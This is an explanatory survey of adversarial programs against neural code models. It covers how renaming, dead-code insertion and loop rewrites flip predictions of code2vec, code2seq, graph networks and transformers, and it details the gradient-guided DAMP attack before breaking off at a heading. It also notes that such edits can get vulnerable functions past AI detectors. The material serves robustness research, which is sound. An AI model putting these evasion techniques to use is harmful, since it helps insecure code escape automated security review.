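# How the architecture of code models affects their vulnerability to adversarial programs

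## How code models read a program, and what an adversarial program changes

Neural models of source code take all or part of a program and predict something about it, such as a method's name, a variable's type, a short summary, or whether the code contains a security flaw. In the late 2010s, these models usually learned a single task from scratch. Since about 2020, most of the field has moved to transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Developers train these transformers on very large amounts of code before adapting them to a task.

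Two programs can behave identically but look quite different, and a neural model may well give different answers about them. When someone rewrites a program without changing what it does, and a model's correct answer becomes a wrong one, the rewritten version is an adversarial program. Such programs are a security concern. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of 149 papers on AI systems for code, lists renamed variables, dead code and behaviour-preserving rewrites among the ways to get a vulnerable function past a detector. The problem also matters in everyday programming, because programmers routinely rename and restructure code, and a tool whose answers change each time is not much use to them.

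How easily a model fails in this way depends partly on its architecture, meaning the form in which it takes in code and the way it combines the parts. The evidence is mixed on whether models that work from a program's structure tolerate a new variable name better than models that work from its text. Some of the inconsistency comes from how researchers measured it.

### What counts as an adversarial program

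*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) defines the attacker's goal. Given a program P for which the model M gives the correct answer, M(P) = y, the attacker looks for a program P′ that behaves exactly like P but for which M gives a wrong answer. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses a particular wrong answer, so that M(P′) = y_bad, and non-targeted if any wrong answer will do. A tiny edit can be enough to change the model's answer. In an example from *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020), renaming one parameter of a Java comparison method from `other` to `var0` changed the model's proposed method name from `compareTo`, which was correct, to `getCount`.

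The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where the attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Every edit to code is visible, as *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) points out, so attacks on code models must instead keep the program's behavior the same. An edit that does this is called a semantics-preserving transformation.

For some tasks, an adversarial edit doesn't have to preserve the program's behaviour. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) study models that predict the types of variables, and they allow an attacker to replace the number 2 with the number 7. This changes what the program computes but not the correct type, so they call such edits label-preserving. An edit only has to keep the correct answer to the model's task the same, and preserving behaviour is usually the safest way to guarantee that.

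Most edits in this literature are of three kinds. Renaming replaces the name of a variable, parameter or function throughout its scope. Insertion adds code that does not affect the result, such as an unused declaration or a branch that never runs. A structural rewrite changes the syntax or the control flow, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or by negating a condition and swapping its two branches. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), Asgari, de Koning and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and found renaming in 86.5 percent of them, dead code in 64.5 percent and control-flow changes in 58 percent. Some edits are more common because they are easier to apply. Yefet and colleagues use only renaming and dead code because a script can apply both safely without analysing the program, whereas reordering two statements requires proof that neither depends on the other.

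### One function in five forms

Here is a short Java method that adds up the numbers in an array.

```java
int sumArray(int[] values) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        total += v;
    }
    return total;
}
```

The simplest way to give this code to a network is as a sequence of tokens. Splitting the text at every name, number and symbol gives 31 tokens, beginning `int`, `sumArray`, `(`, `int`. A recurrent network processes them in order, carrying a running state from one to the next. Nothing in this input marks where the loop ends or that the three appearances of `total` are one variable, so the model must learn this from examples. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) regard this as the main drawback of learning from surface text, because the model must relearn the language's syntax, which may take a prohibitive amount of data.

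A parser already knows the syntax. Its output is an abstract syntax tree, with language constructs as inner nodes and names, types and constants as leaves:

```
Method
├─ int
├─ Parameter
│  ├─ ArrayType ─ int
│  └─ values
└─ Block
   ├─ Declaration ─ int, total, 0
   ├─ ForEach
   │  ├─ Declaration ─ int, v
   │  ├─ values
   │  └─ Block
   │     └─ AddAssign ─ total, v
   └─ Return ─ total
```

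Parsers differ in detail, but the tree has 12 leaves by this count. The method's own name is left out because models of this type are often used to predict it.

Some networks take the syntax tree as a flattened list of nodes. Syntax-path models, the best known of which are code2vec and code2seq, split it into paths between leaves. Each path climbs from one leaf to the lowest ancestor the two leaves share, then descends to the other leaf. The path from `total` to `v` inside the loop is `total` ↑ AddAssign ↓ `v`, and the path from the declaration of `total` to its return is `total` ↑ Declaration ↑ Block ↓ Return ↓ `total`. The model receives the whole function as an unordered bag of these paths, each with the labels of its two leaves.

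A program graph keeps the syntax tree and adds edges. Bielik and Vechev give every node a type (such as identifier or binary expression) and a value (such as `total`, `+` or `0`), and connect nodes with three kinds of edge: syntax-tree edges, edges between uses of the same variable, and edges from a return statement to its function. Other designs add data-flow edges, which run from where the program writes a value to where it may read that value. In the example, one data-flow edge runs from `total = 0` to `total += v`. Another runs from `total += v` to itself, because each pass through the loop reads the value the previous pass wrote. Two more lead to `return total`, one from `total += v` and one from `total = 0`, which covers the case of an empty array.

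Pretrained transformers go back to reading programs as text, but they split names into subword tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. For example, `sumArray` may become `sum` and `Array`. This lets them represent any name, including one an attacker made up, whereas a model with a vocabulary of whole names treats every unfamiliar name as the same unknown symbol. Some transformers, such as GraphCodeBERT, also take data-flow information as input.

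Now apply one edit of each kind. Rename `total`. Or insert the unused line `int spare = 0;` after the declaration of `total`. Or replace the loop with this one:

```java
int i = 0;
while (i < values.length) {
    total += values[i];
    i++;
}
```

| Form | Renaming `total` | Inserting `int spare = 0;` | Rewriting the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sequence | 3 of 31 tokens change; order and length stay | 5 new tokens; everything after them moves along | The loop's tokens change; everything after them moves along |
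| Syntax tree | 3 leaf labels change; the shape stays | One new branch with 3 leaves | Nodes disappear and others replace them |
| Leaf-to-leaf paths | End labels change on 30 of 66 pairs; the routes between them stay | 39 new pairs; the old 66 stay | 45 of the 66 old pairs disappear; 115 new ones appear |
| Program graph | 3 node values change; every edge stays | New nodes, with syntax edges to the rest but no data-flow edges | Syntax edges change; the data flow from `total = 0` through the loop to the return stays |
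| Subword tokens | All 3 occurrences change, and may split into more or fewer pieces | New pieces; everything after them moves along | The loop's pieces change; everything after them moves along |

The last cell in the graph row is the best argument for graph models. The loop looks very different after the change, but `total` still starts at zero, accumulates in a loop and is output at the end, and the data-flow edges record this. A trained network may not use those edges, however.

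### Counting leaf pairs

The figures in the row for paths come from counting pairs of leaves in the syntax tree. A tree with n leaves has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a tree with 12 leaves has 66.

The variable `total` fills 3 of the tree's 12 leaves. Renaming it changes 30 of the 66 pairs of leaves, or 45 percent of the model's input, even though the tree keeps its shape. In 27 of these pairs one leaf changes, and in the other 3 both do. Code2vec represents each pair by joining three vectors, one for the path through the tree and one for each leaf. Renaming `total` doesn't change the path vectors, but it replaces one or both leaf vectors in each of the 30 pairs, which is a large disturbance for a model that supposedly works from structure.

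Inserting the unused declaration adds 3 leaves (`int`, `spare` and `0`), so the tree now has 15 leaves and 105 pairs. The original 66 pairs are unchanged, and the other 39 are new.

But the 66 old pairs now share the bag with 39 new ones. Code2vec condenses the bag into one vector by taking a weighted average, and it learns how much weight to give each pair. These weights, called attention, always add up to 1. If every pair had the same score, the old ones would hold 66/105 of the weight, about 63 percent, and the dilution would probably be harmless. But attention weights grow exponentially with the score. If one new pair scores 5 points above the other 104, and those all score the same, its share is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 104), or 59 percent, so a line that does nothing decides most of the answer. An attacker who can choose the name of the unused variable looks for one that produces such a pair.

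The structural rewrite is the most destructive. Five of the original 12 leaves sit inside the old loop, so only the 21 pairs among the other seven remain, and 45 pairs disappear. The new version has 17 leaves and 136 pairs, 115 of them new.

In practice, models do not use every pair. They limit path length and, when a function yields too many pairs, take a sample. The length limit drops many of the paths between distant statements, so an edit affects fewer pairs than the full count suggests. Sampling can increase an edit's effect, because in a long function, pairs from inserted code may displace original pairs that would otherwise have been sampled.

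### How far a change can travel

A graph neural network gives each node a vector and updates it repeatedly from the vectors of the neighbours. The step is called message passing, and in its generic form it looks like this:

```
h_v(t+1) = U( h_v(t),  Σ M_e( h_u(t) ) )      summed over all edges e from a node u to v
```

Here h_v(t) is the vector of node v after t steps. The function M_e turns a neighbour's vector into a message, usually with separate learned weights for each type of edge, and U combines the sum of the messages with the node's current vector. In the gated graph neural network (GGNN), U is a small recurrent unit.

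In each step a node receives messages only from its direct neighbours, so after T steps a change can have reached only nodes up to T edges away. The name `spare` in the inserted line is four syntax edges from the `total` that the method returns, by a path through its declaration, the enclosing block and the return statement. With three steps of message passing along these edges, the attacker's choice of name cannot affect the vector of that `total`. Extra edges shorten such distances. The declared `total` and the returned `total` are four edges apart in the tree but only one apart along the data flow, which helps the model connect them but also lets the effect of a renaming pass between them in one step.

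Distance from an edit protects a model's prediction more in some tasks than in others. A model that predicts the type of one variable bases its answer on one node, which a faraway edit may never affect. A model that names the whole method has to combine all the nodes, including `spare`, into a single vector, so distance offers very little protection.

Self-attention, the core operation of a transformer, has no such horizon. Each token i gets a new vector by averaging over all tokens j:

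```
z_i = Σ_j a_ij · c_j        a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)
```

The network computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a content vector c. The queries and keys have length d. The weight a_ij is how much token j contributes to token i, and the sum runs over the whole input, so every token can affect every other in a single layer. (In models that generate text from left to right, a token affects only itself and those after it.) An inserted line is therefore never too far away from a token to affect it. But the network need not give the line any weight, and training could in principle teach a transformer to ignore dead code wherever it appears. The architecture permits both outcomes, so experiments have to determine which one occurs.

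### What the percentages measure

Rabin and colleagues use the prediction change percentage, the share of transformed programs on which the model's output differs from its output on the original:

```
PCP = 100 × (transformed programs with a different prediction) / (all transformed programs)
```

This number counts any change in the model's answer, including a change from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. Rabin and colleagues therefore also sort the outcomes into five groups: still correct, correct but now wrong, wrong but now correct, still wrong with the same answer, and still wrong with a different answer.

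The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. For vulnerability detectors, the counterpart is the evasion rate, which is the share of initially flagged vulnerable functions that the detector misses after the attack rewrites them.

Bielik and Vechev report robustness, and define it severely. It is the share of all samples for which no valid modification leads to a wrong answer. One success among a thousand attempts makes the sample a failure, and a sample that the model got wrong from the start is a failure too. (A model that declines to answer does not lose the point.)

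An invented example shows how much these measures can differ for one model in one run. The model answers correctly on 60 of 100 programs. After one rewrite of each program, 12 of the 60 correct answers become wrong. Of the 40 wrong answers, 4 become correct and 10 change to a different wrong answer. The prediction change percentage is 26, and the attack success rate is 12 out of 60, or 20 percent. Accuracy falls by only 8 points, from 60 to 52 percent, because the 4 corrections offset some of the 12 new errors. Robustness is 48 percent.

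Studies don't all report the same metrics, though it would help if they did. Asgari and colleagues counted over 60 different metric labels in the 45 studies they examined, many of which appeared in only one or two papers. They also found that authors rarely give confidence intervals.

### Fixed edits, black-box search and gradient-guided search

A bigger source of confusion is that "robustness test" covers three quite different procedures.

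With fixed transformations, the researcher chooses an edit in advance, applies it and runs the model on the result. Rabin and colleagues, for example, rename variables to `var0`, `var1` and so on. They call the property they test generalizability rather than robustness, partly because no adversary is involved. This kind of test estimates how well a model handles edits made for reasons other than fooling it. The estimate is only as realistic as the edit, but when Rabin and colleagues checked, more than 75,000 Java classes on GitHub used the name `var0`.

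In a black-box search, the attacker queries the model, looks at the output and tries again. One widely used method, MHM, draws replacement names at random from a vocabulary and is more likely to keep those that lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. Another, ALERT, first masks each name in turn to find those the prediction depends on, then tries replacements for them. If that fails, it uses a genetic algorithm to evolve combinations of names. Both methods need the model's output probabilities. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) notes that this rules them out for code search and for tasks in which the model writes text, so it uses a set of fixed transformations for those tasks instead.

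Gradient-guided search needs more access still. In training, the gradient shows how to change the network's weights so as to reduce the error on a given input. Yefet and colleagues turn this round, hold the weights constant and ask how to change the input:

```
new name = argmax( e − η · ∇_e J(θ, c, y_bad) )
```

The vector e has one entry per name in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current name and zeros elsewhere. J is the model's training loss on the code c, computed as if the wrong label y_bad were correct, θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. The largest entry of the result identifies the most promising replacement name, which the attacker tries, repeating the process if necessary. The attacker needs access to the model's weights, or to those of an imitation trained on the model's answers. The method works only for names, because swapping two statements is not a differentiable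 operation. Findings from gradient-guided attacks therefore apply to renaming variables or choosing names for inserted ones, but not to structural rewrites.

Prediction change percentages and attack success rates are not directly comparable, mainly because a search succeeds if any of its attempts works, while a fixed test makes only one attempt. If a random new name fools a model 5 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the same model can still have a prediction change percentage of 5 and an attack success rate near 90 under the same kind of edit.

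An attack's success rate depends partly on its search budget. Yefet and colleagues limit their search to three successive steps against GGNN but allow ten against GNN-FiLM, another graph network, to get a success rate close to that on the other models. Bielik and Vechev run 1,000 iterations of renaming and another 300 of structural edits on each sample. Even within one paper, the attack can differ somewhat between architectures. Against code2vec, Yefet and colleagues choose among whole names in the model's vocabulary, while against the graph networks, which read names letter by letter, they can assemble any string of characters. Tasks also differ in how many answers the model could switch between. A detector has two, while a method-naming model chooses among a great many names, several of which may be nearly as good as the original.

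The comparisons worth most are those in which one study runs the same edits, with the same budget, against several architectures on one task.

### Rewrites that break the program

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the rewritten program still does what the original did. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, checked this while looking for transformations to reuse in their own tool. They found 28 publications that described 94 transformations. Four of the publications had each shared code for several transformations that work on C or C++, 39 in all. Hort and colleagues applied these to functions from Devign, a standard collection of C and C++ functions labeled for vulnerability, and read up to 20 results for each transformation. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what a function did.

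Some transformations fail for mundane reasons. One moved the declaration of a loop counter into the loop's header, so any later loop that used the same counter referred to a variable that did not exist. Even renaming, which is supposed to be safe, can fail, as it did with a tool that did not account for functions with embedded assembly code.

Hort and colleagues rejected 23 of the 39 transformations (59 percent), but this does not show that most published attacks rest on broken code. They dropped a transformation as soon as it broke a single function, so 59 percent is a share of transformations, not of programs. A transformation that breaks only 5 percent of functions has a 64 percent chance of breaking at least one in a sample of 20. Two of the four sets also came from research on identifying who wrote a piece of code, and transformations designed for whole files were applied to single functions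 from other projects. The transformations may have broken less code in the original experiments.

Invalid rewrites can make a reported attack rate too high or too low. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 programs, and 10 of the 100 rewrites are invalid. If the model failed on all 10, the rate on valid programs is 50 out of 90, or 56 percent. If it failed on none of them, the rate is 60 out of 90, or 67 percent. There is more reason to suspect inflation when the attack uses a search, because the search keeps whichever version disrupts the model's output most, and that version may well be invalid. In vulnerability detection, a rewrite that changes behaviour can also remove the flaw and make the original label wrong, so a detector that stops flagging the function is then right.

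Broken code explains only part of the models' fragility. The 16 transformations that passed inspection still changed 49 percent of the predictions of two pretrained detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, which is close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. When Hort and colleagues took a majority vote over the original and rewritten versions of each function, VulBERTa's accuracy fell from 64.7 to about 51 percent. Since 54 percent of the functions in Devign are non-vulnerable, labeling every function non-vulnerable would have been about as accurate or better. The detectors seem to have been weak at the task before anyone attacked them, which probably accounts for some of the 49 percent.

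Later work has checked its rewritten programs more carefully. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on graph-based vulnerability detectors, compiled every rewritten file, and two of its authors compared 100 of them with the originals by hand and found no faults. Compilation would have caught the missing loop counter, but not a loop that runs once too often. Finding no faults in a sample of 100 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Hort and colleagues would like proofs of correctness. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) also calls for provably correct transformation engines, for use in adversarial training, where a model learns from the worst rewritten versions of each program that a search can find.

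Rewrites that break the program distort comparisons between architectures less than they distort the absolute rates, as long as every model is tested on the same rewritten programs. Attacks that search for rewrites against each model don't meet this condition, because each model gets a different set. Structural rewrites deserve the most suspicion because they are the hardest to apply correctly, and they are also the edits that matter most for judging graph models.

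## Method naming: syntax paths and program graphs under six rewrites

Rabin and colleagues ran the same rewritten programs through two syntax-path models and a graph model. The task was to predict a Java method's name from its body. The models were code2vec, code2seq and a gated graph neural network (GGNN), which all date from 2017 and 2018. (Some researchers still use the GGNN: *EmbeddedKittens* (2026) evaluates one with the same kinds of edge on programs in Scratch, a visual language for beginners.)

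They trained each model on three collections of GitHub projects. Java-small has about 700,000 methods from 11 projects, Java-med has 4 million from 1,000 projects, and Java-large has 16 million from about 9,500. That gave nine trained models, which they tested on methods from projects outside the training data.

### From a method body to a name

Code2vec joins the three vectors of each leaf pair and then computes:

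```
c_i = tanh( W · [left leaf ; path ; right leaf] )
α_i = exp(c_i · a) / Σ_j exp(c_j · a)
v   = Σ_i α_i · c_i
P(name) = exp(v · n_name) / Σ_m exp(v · n_m)
```

The matrix W compresses the three vectors into one. The attention vector a, which is the same for every method, sets the weight of each path in the average v. The model picks the name whose vector n has the largest product with v, and it can only pick a complete name that occurred in training.

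Code2vec learns a single vector for each whole path. Two paths that differ in one node therefore have separate vectors, and nothing in the architecture makes those vectors similar. Alon and colleagues kept vectors for the million most common paths and sampled up to 200 leaf pairs per method. More than 95 percent of the paths in their test set had occurred in training, but the test set contained ordinary programs, not rewritten ones.

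*Code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) replaced the path table with a recurrent network that processes each path node by node, in both directions. This network can encode any path, including one that was not in the training data, and can give similar vectors to two paths that differ only in whether they pass through a `for` node or a `while` node. Code2seq also splits names into words, so the vector for `ArrayList` is the sum of those for `Array` and `List`. A decoder then generates the method name one word at a time, so it can produce names that no method in the training data had. It computes new attention weights over the paths for each word.

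The GGNN works on a program graph. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, used ten types of edge, which *JEMMA* (2022), a dataset of Java programs, lists as follows:

| Edge type | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Child | A syntax-tree node and its children |
| NextToken | A token and the one after it |
| LastRead, LastWrite | A use of a variable and the places where the program may last have read or written it |
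| ComputedFrom | An assigned variable and the variables in the expression assigned to it |
| LastLexicalUse | A variable and its previous appearance in the text |
| GuardedBy, GuardedByNegation | A variable in a block and the condition that controls the block |
| ReturnTo | A return and the method's declaration |
| FormalArgName | An argument in a call and the matching parameter |

Each node starts with a vector made from its type, such as `Return`, and its token, such as `total`. Allamanis and colleagues then ran eight steps of message passing, since fewer gave worse results and more added little. To get from nodes to a name, Rabin and colleagues followed Fernandes, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2018), in *Structured Neural Summarization*, who combine the final node vectors into one:

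```
graph vector = Σ_v σ( w(h_v) ) · g(h_v)
```

Here w and g are learned functions, and σ turns the output of w into a weight between 0 and 1. Unlike code2vec's attention weights, these do not have to add up to 1, so an inserted node takes no weight away from the others. It does send messages to its neighbours and then add its own term to the sum. A recurrent decoder then generates the name word by word.

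### Six edits and 2.8 million programs

Besides renaming variables, Rabin and colleagues used five edits. Boolean exchange flipped the value of a true-or-false variable and adjusted the rest of the method to match. Loop exchange turned `for` loops into `while` loops or the reverse. Statement swap exchanged two independent statements, and switch-to-if replaced a `switch` with an equivalent `if`. The last edit inserted an unused string declaration into a random block.

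Rabin and colleagues made one change at a time, so a method with three variables produced three renamed versions. This gave 2,822,810 rewritten methods. The table shows the prediction change percentage for each edit, averaged over the three datasets and weighted by number of programs.

| Edit | Rewritten methods | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 1,810,896 | 44.85 | 48.46 | 33.39 |
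| Boolean exchange | 22,466 | 49.21 | 48.98 | 32.50 |
| Loop exchange | 78,358 | 52.25 | 44.01 | 33.22 |
| Statement swap | 128,853 | 65.35 | 43.27 | 29.02 |
| Switch-to-if | 15,263 | 38.42 | 32.78 | 44.82 |
| Unused statement | 766,974 | 33.82 | 39.20 | 38.51 |

The GGNN has the lowest rate of the three models for four of the six edits. It has the highest rate for switch-to-if and the second lowest for the unused statement.

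Comparing figures along a row is safer than comparing them down a column, because the three models in each row were tested on the same programs. The programs differ between rows, since only about 3 percent of the Java-large test methods contain a `switch` to rewrite, while nearly all of them can take an unused statement. Methods with two swappable statements are also likely to be longer than average, and the path models' predictions changed more often on long methods, whatever the edit. Some of code2vec's 65 percent on statement swaps may therefore be due to method length.

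### Names, order and loops

The path models have trouble with renaming because most of their accuracy comes from names. Alon and colleagues measured this for code2vec by hiding parts of its input and computing the F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the words of the predicted name. The full model scored 58.4. It still scored 40.6 without the paths, but only 12.3 without the leaf values. Code2seq also depends on its leaves. Its score fell from 53.2 to 48.5 without the inner nodes and to 26.1 without the leaf tokens.

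Node labels in the GGNN also contain names, so it is not immune to renaming, but its edges stay the same.

Statement swaps are more puzzling, because code2vec treats a method as an unordered bag of paths, so swapping two statements should have little effect. Rabin and colleagues think the damage probably comes from the path vectors. Code2vec learns one vector for each complete path, whereas code2seq processes each path in both directions and so should be less sensitive to order. They did not test this explanation.

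An example shows how swapping two statements could affect the models differently. Suppose a block contains `log(x);` followed by `total = 0;`, and the extractor records each pair of leaves once, from the earlier leaf to the later. The path between the two names is `x` ↑ Call ↑ Block ↓ Assign ↓ `total`. After the swap it becomes `total` ↑ Assign ↑ Block ↓ Call ↓ `x`. Code2vec has a different vector for the reversed path, or none if that path was rare in training. Code2seq builds the new path from the same nodes. Code2vec also discards paths between statements that are too far apart in the same block, so a swap can change which paths it keeps.

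The effect also appeared with a different set of swaps. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Rabin and Alipour, 2020), an earlier study without the graph model, tested 428,263 swaps on Java-large, compared with 74,973 in the later study. The swaps changed 57 percent of code2vec's answers and 44 percent of code2seq's.

The same explanation fits loop exchange. Replacing one loop node gives code2vec a new set of whole paths, while code2seq's paths keep most of their nodes, and code2seq's rate is 8 points lower. The GGNN's rate is another 11 points lower. Changing the loop or swapping independent statements leaves its data-flow edges almost intact, as a defender of graph models would have predicted.

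### Why switch-to-if looks bad for the graph model

Rabin and colleagues attribute the GGNN's two weak results to the nodes that the edits add. Message passing runs for only a few steps, and irrelevant nodes send messages along with the relevant ones, so useful information may get lost. A path model can give the new paths little attention. Structural rewrites disturb the graphs in vulnerability detectors in a similar way. *NatGVD* gives an example in which negating a condition adds nodes and moves others further apart.

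This explanation is reasonable for the unused statement but does not fit switch-to-if very well. Loop exchange also removes and inserts nodes, yet the GGNN did best on it. On Java-small, the GGNN changed only 31 percent of its answers under switch-to-if, compared with 69 percent for code2vec and 62 percent for code2seq. That test had only 259 programs, but a weakness built into message passing should have appeared there too.

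Java-large supplied almost three quarters of the switch-to-if programs. Splitting its results by whether the model was right before the edit, using the breakdown that Rabin and colleagues publish, gives a different picture:

| Switch-to-if on Java-large (percent) | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs named correctly before the edit | 53.9 | 57.5 | 9.6 |
| Correct answers that changed | 10.4 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
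| Wrong answers that changed | 53.6 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| All answers that changed | 30.3 | 29.1 | 45.5 |

The GGNN changed a smaller share of its correct answers and of its wrong answers than either path model, but a larger share of its answers overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happened because wrong answers change far more often than correct ones, and 90 percent of the GGNN's answers were wrong before the rewrites. If the GGNN had kept its two rates of change but been right as often as code2seq, it would have changed about 23 percent of its answers, the lowest share of the three models. Pooling all three datasets gives the same reversal, although the GGNN's lead over code2seq on wrong answers shrinks to about one percentage point.

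So the GGNN's poor result on switch-to-if is mostly due to its low accuracy in naming these methods even before the rewrite. Code2vec named 54 percent of them correctly, about twice its rate on the whole Java-large test set. Many near-identical methods in the data could explain that, but Rabin and colleagues do not investigate this.

### Changes to correct answers

The same problem affects the whole table of prediction changes. Wrong predictions outnumbered correct ones by 2.8 to 1 on average, and at least four fifths of the rewritten programs came from methods the model had already misnamed. Renaming variables changed 55 percent of the predictions made by code2vec trained on Java-small, but nearly all of these went from one wrong name to another. Only about 1 percent of all predictions went from right to wrong.

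For anyone worried about adversarial programs, the more useful number is the share of correct predictions that an edit turned wrong. Across all edits and datasets it ranged as follows:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 10.45% | 42.86% |
| code2seq | 9.19% | 36.36% |
| GGNN | 1.90% | 8.58% |

The GGNN's worst result is better than the best result of either path model, so by this measure it was the most stable under every edit on every dataset, including the two edits where it seemed to do badly. This is the study's best evidence for the graph model, and much stronger than the total change percentages.

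Each model has its own set of correct answers, so the GGNN might have kept more of them only because they were for easy methods, such as one-line getters, that would have survived the edits in any model. This seems unlikely on Java-small, where the GGNN named 22 percent of the test methods correctly before the unused statement was added, compared with 10 percent for code2vec and 14 percent for code2seq. It then lost only 4 percent of those answers, while the path models lost 18 and 24 percent. The explanation is more plausible on Java-large, where the GGNN was the least accurate of the three. Testing only methods that all three models had named correctly would show whether easier methods account for the difference.

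### More edits and more training data

Rabin and colleagues also applied an edit everywhere it would fit in a method, instead of in one place. The predictions of code2vec and code2seq then changed clearly more often, except in one comparison with only 13 programs. The GGNN's predictions changed about as often as with a single edit, and in some cases slightly less often.

They repeated the test on methods with at least four possible locations, rewriting a random quarter, half or three quarters of them. For renaming on Java-large, code2vec's change rate rose from 46 to 53 to 57 percent and code2seq's from 43 to 54 to 59 percent. The GGNN's rate stayed between 33 and 36 percent.

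That flat line is odd. Renaming a quarter of the variables changes a third of the GGNN's answers, which suggests that it depends on variable names, but then renaming three quarters should change more. The most likely explanation is that many of its wrong answers were near-ties that almost any change to the program could flip, while its other answers were stable. Some of the changes may also be noise from extracting the graphs or, in the path models, from sampling the paths. Running unchanged programs through each model twice would have measured this noise, but the study reports no such control.

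More training data seems to have helped the path models. Under renaming, code2vec's change rate fell from 55 percent on Java-small to 47 on Java-med and 42 on Java-large, and code2seq's fell from 57 to 49 to 47. The GGNN's rate went from 28 to 36 to 32 percent. Better accuracy explains some of the path models' improvement, since correct answers are more stable than wrong ones. But their correct answers also became more stable. Renaming turned 34 percent of code2vec's correct answers wrong on Java-small and 17 percent on Java-large. The three datasets also have different test projects (Java-small has only one), so they differ in more than training set size.

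### Do the dependency edges deserve the credit?

Rabin and colleagues' F1 scores appear to contradict their conclusion that models which encode data and control dependencies seem to generalize better than models built only on syntax trees. On Java-large, inserting an unused statement lowered code2seq's F1 from 59.2 to 56.6 and the GGNN's from 55.2 to 36.1.

That comparison is unreliable, however, because the scores before and after the edit were probably not computed in quite the same way. The GGNN got 23.5 percent of these names exactly right both before and after the edit, because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Nearly all of the 19-point fall would therefore have to come from the 33 percent of answers that changed from one wrong name to another. Their scores would have to drop by close to 60 points on average, but a rough calculation puts the average wrong answer's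 score at only about 40 before the edit. The comparison is even less reliable for the other edits, since their "after" figures count a method once for every place where the edit fits.

The graph model therefore keeps its advantage on correct answers, but the study does not show that dependency edges caused it. Rabin and colleagues had to write their own graph extractor, which produced only seven of the ten edge types because the other three required intensive analysis. They mention data-dependency edges but do not list the seven types, so it is unclear how much control information the model had.

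The three models also differ in much more than their input. Code2vec selects a whole name while the other two compose one, and code2seq's decoder attends to individual paths. Fernandes and colleagues found that changing the decoder can improve accuracy nearly as much as adding a graph, though their result does not show the same for stability. On Java-small, a recurrent model without a graph scored an F1 of 35.8. Adding a graph network raised this to 44.7, and letting the decoder copy words from the method's body instead raised it to 42.5. Their graph also had no data-flow edges, only edges for syntax, token order and the previous appearance of each name.

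Rabin and colleagues could have tested their explanation by training the same GGNN with and without its dependency edges and running the six edits on both versions, but they did not. Three of them, Bui, Yu and Jiang (2020), reported a result that counts against that explanation in *TreeCaps*. Their model uses only the syntax tree and combines its nodes by a routing procedure that favours the most strongly activated features. They report that it was more accurate than code2vec, code2seq and a GGNN, and kept its predictions more often under three types of behaviour-preserving edit. They were evaluating their own model, so the result should be treated with some caution, but if it holds, a network can be stable under these edits without dependency edges.

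Nor did any of the six edits involve a search, so the GGNN's stability under them may not carry over to gradient-guided attacks.

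## Gradient-guided renaming and dead code against code2vec and graph networks

Yefet and colleagues used a search to attack code2vec, a GGNN, and a newer graph network called GNN-FiLM. Their attack, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), makes one small edit per program, either renaming a variable or adding an unused declaration. It uses the model's gradient to choose the name.

### From a gradient to a name

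A network like code2vec looks up each name's vector in a table E, which has one row per name in the vocabulary. Software normally does this by row number, and a gradient with respect to a row number is useless because it is zero almost everywhere. Yefet and colleagues therefore write the lookup as a multiplication by e, the vector that marks the current name with a 1:

```
x = Eᵀ · e              the vector of the current name
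∇_e J = E · ∇_x J       one number for every name in the vocabulary
```

A targeted attack needs a name that lowers J, the loss on the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose ∇_x J is (2, −1). Its dot product with a name's vector is −1 if the vector is (0, 1) and −5 if the vector is (−2, 1), so DAMP tries the second name. DAMP ranks the whole vocabulary this way with a single gradient calculation.

The ranking is an estimate that is accurate for tiny changes to x, but replacing one name with another is a large change. DAMP therefore checks each candidate by running the model on the renamed program, and if none works, it calculates new gradients from the new names. Against code2vec, it followed the two best names at each of two steps, for at most six candidates, and the search took a few seconds at most. A non-targeted attack works the same way, except that J is calculated with the correct answer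 and DAMP looks for names that increase J.

To insert dead code, DAMP declares an unused, randomly named variable at the end of the method, then renames it as it would any other. Putting the declaration elsewhere worked about as well in preliminary tests.

### Names that act as labels

In one of the paper's examples, code2vec correctly names a Java bubble sort `sort` with a probability of 98.54 percent. When DAMP renames the parameter `array` to `ttypes`, the prediction becomes `contains`, with a probability of 99.97 percent. When DAMP instead adds the line `int upperhexdigits;`, the prediction becomes `escape`, with a probability of 100 percent.

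Renaming the loop variable to `upperhexdigits` in a method that code2vec had correctly named `contains` also changes the prediction to `escape`. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` makes code2vec predict `sort` for a method that reverses an array and for another that finds an element's index. These names seem to work almost as labels, probably because each occurred in training mainly in one kind of method.

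A simple baseline supports this. For each target label, it picks the variable names that occurred most exclusively under that label in the training data, without using the model. It beat DAMP's renaming on 4 of the 10 labels tested. But most adversarial names are less portable than `introsorter`, and Yefet and colleagues found that they generally do not transfer between programs.

### What GNN-FiLM adds to a GGNN

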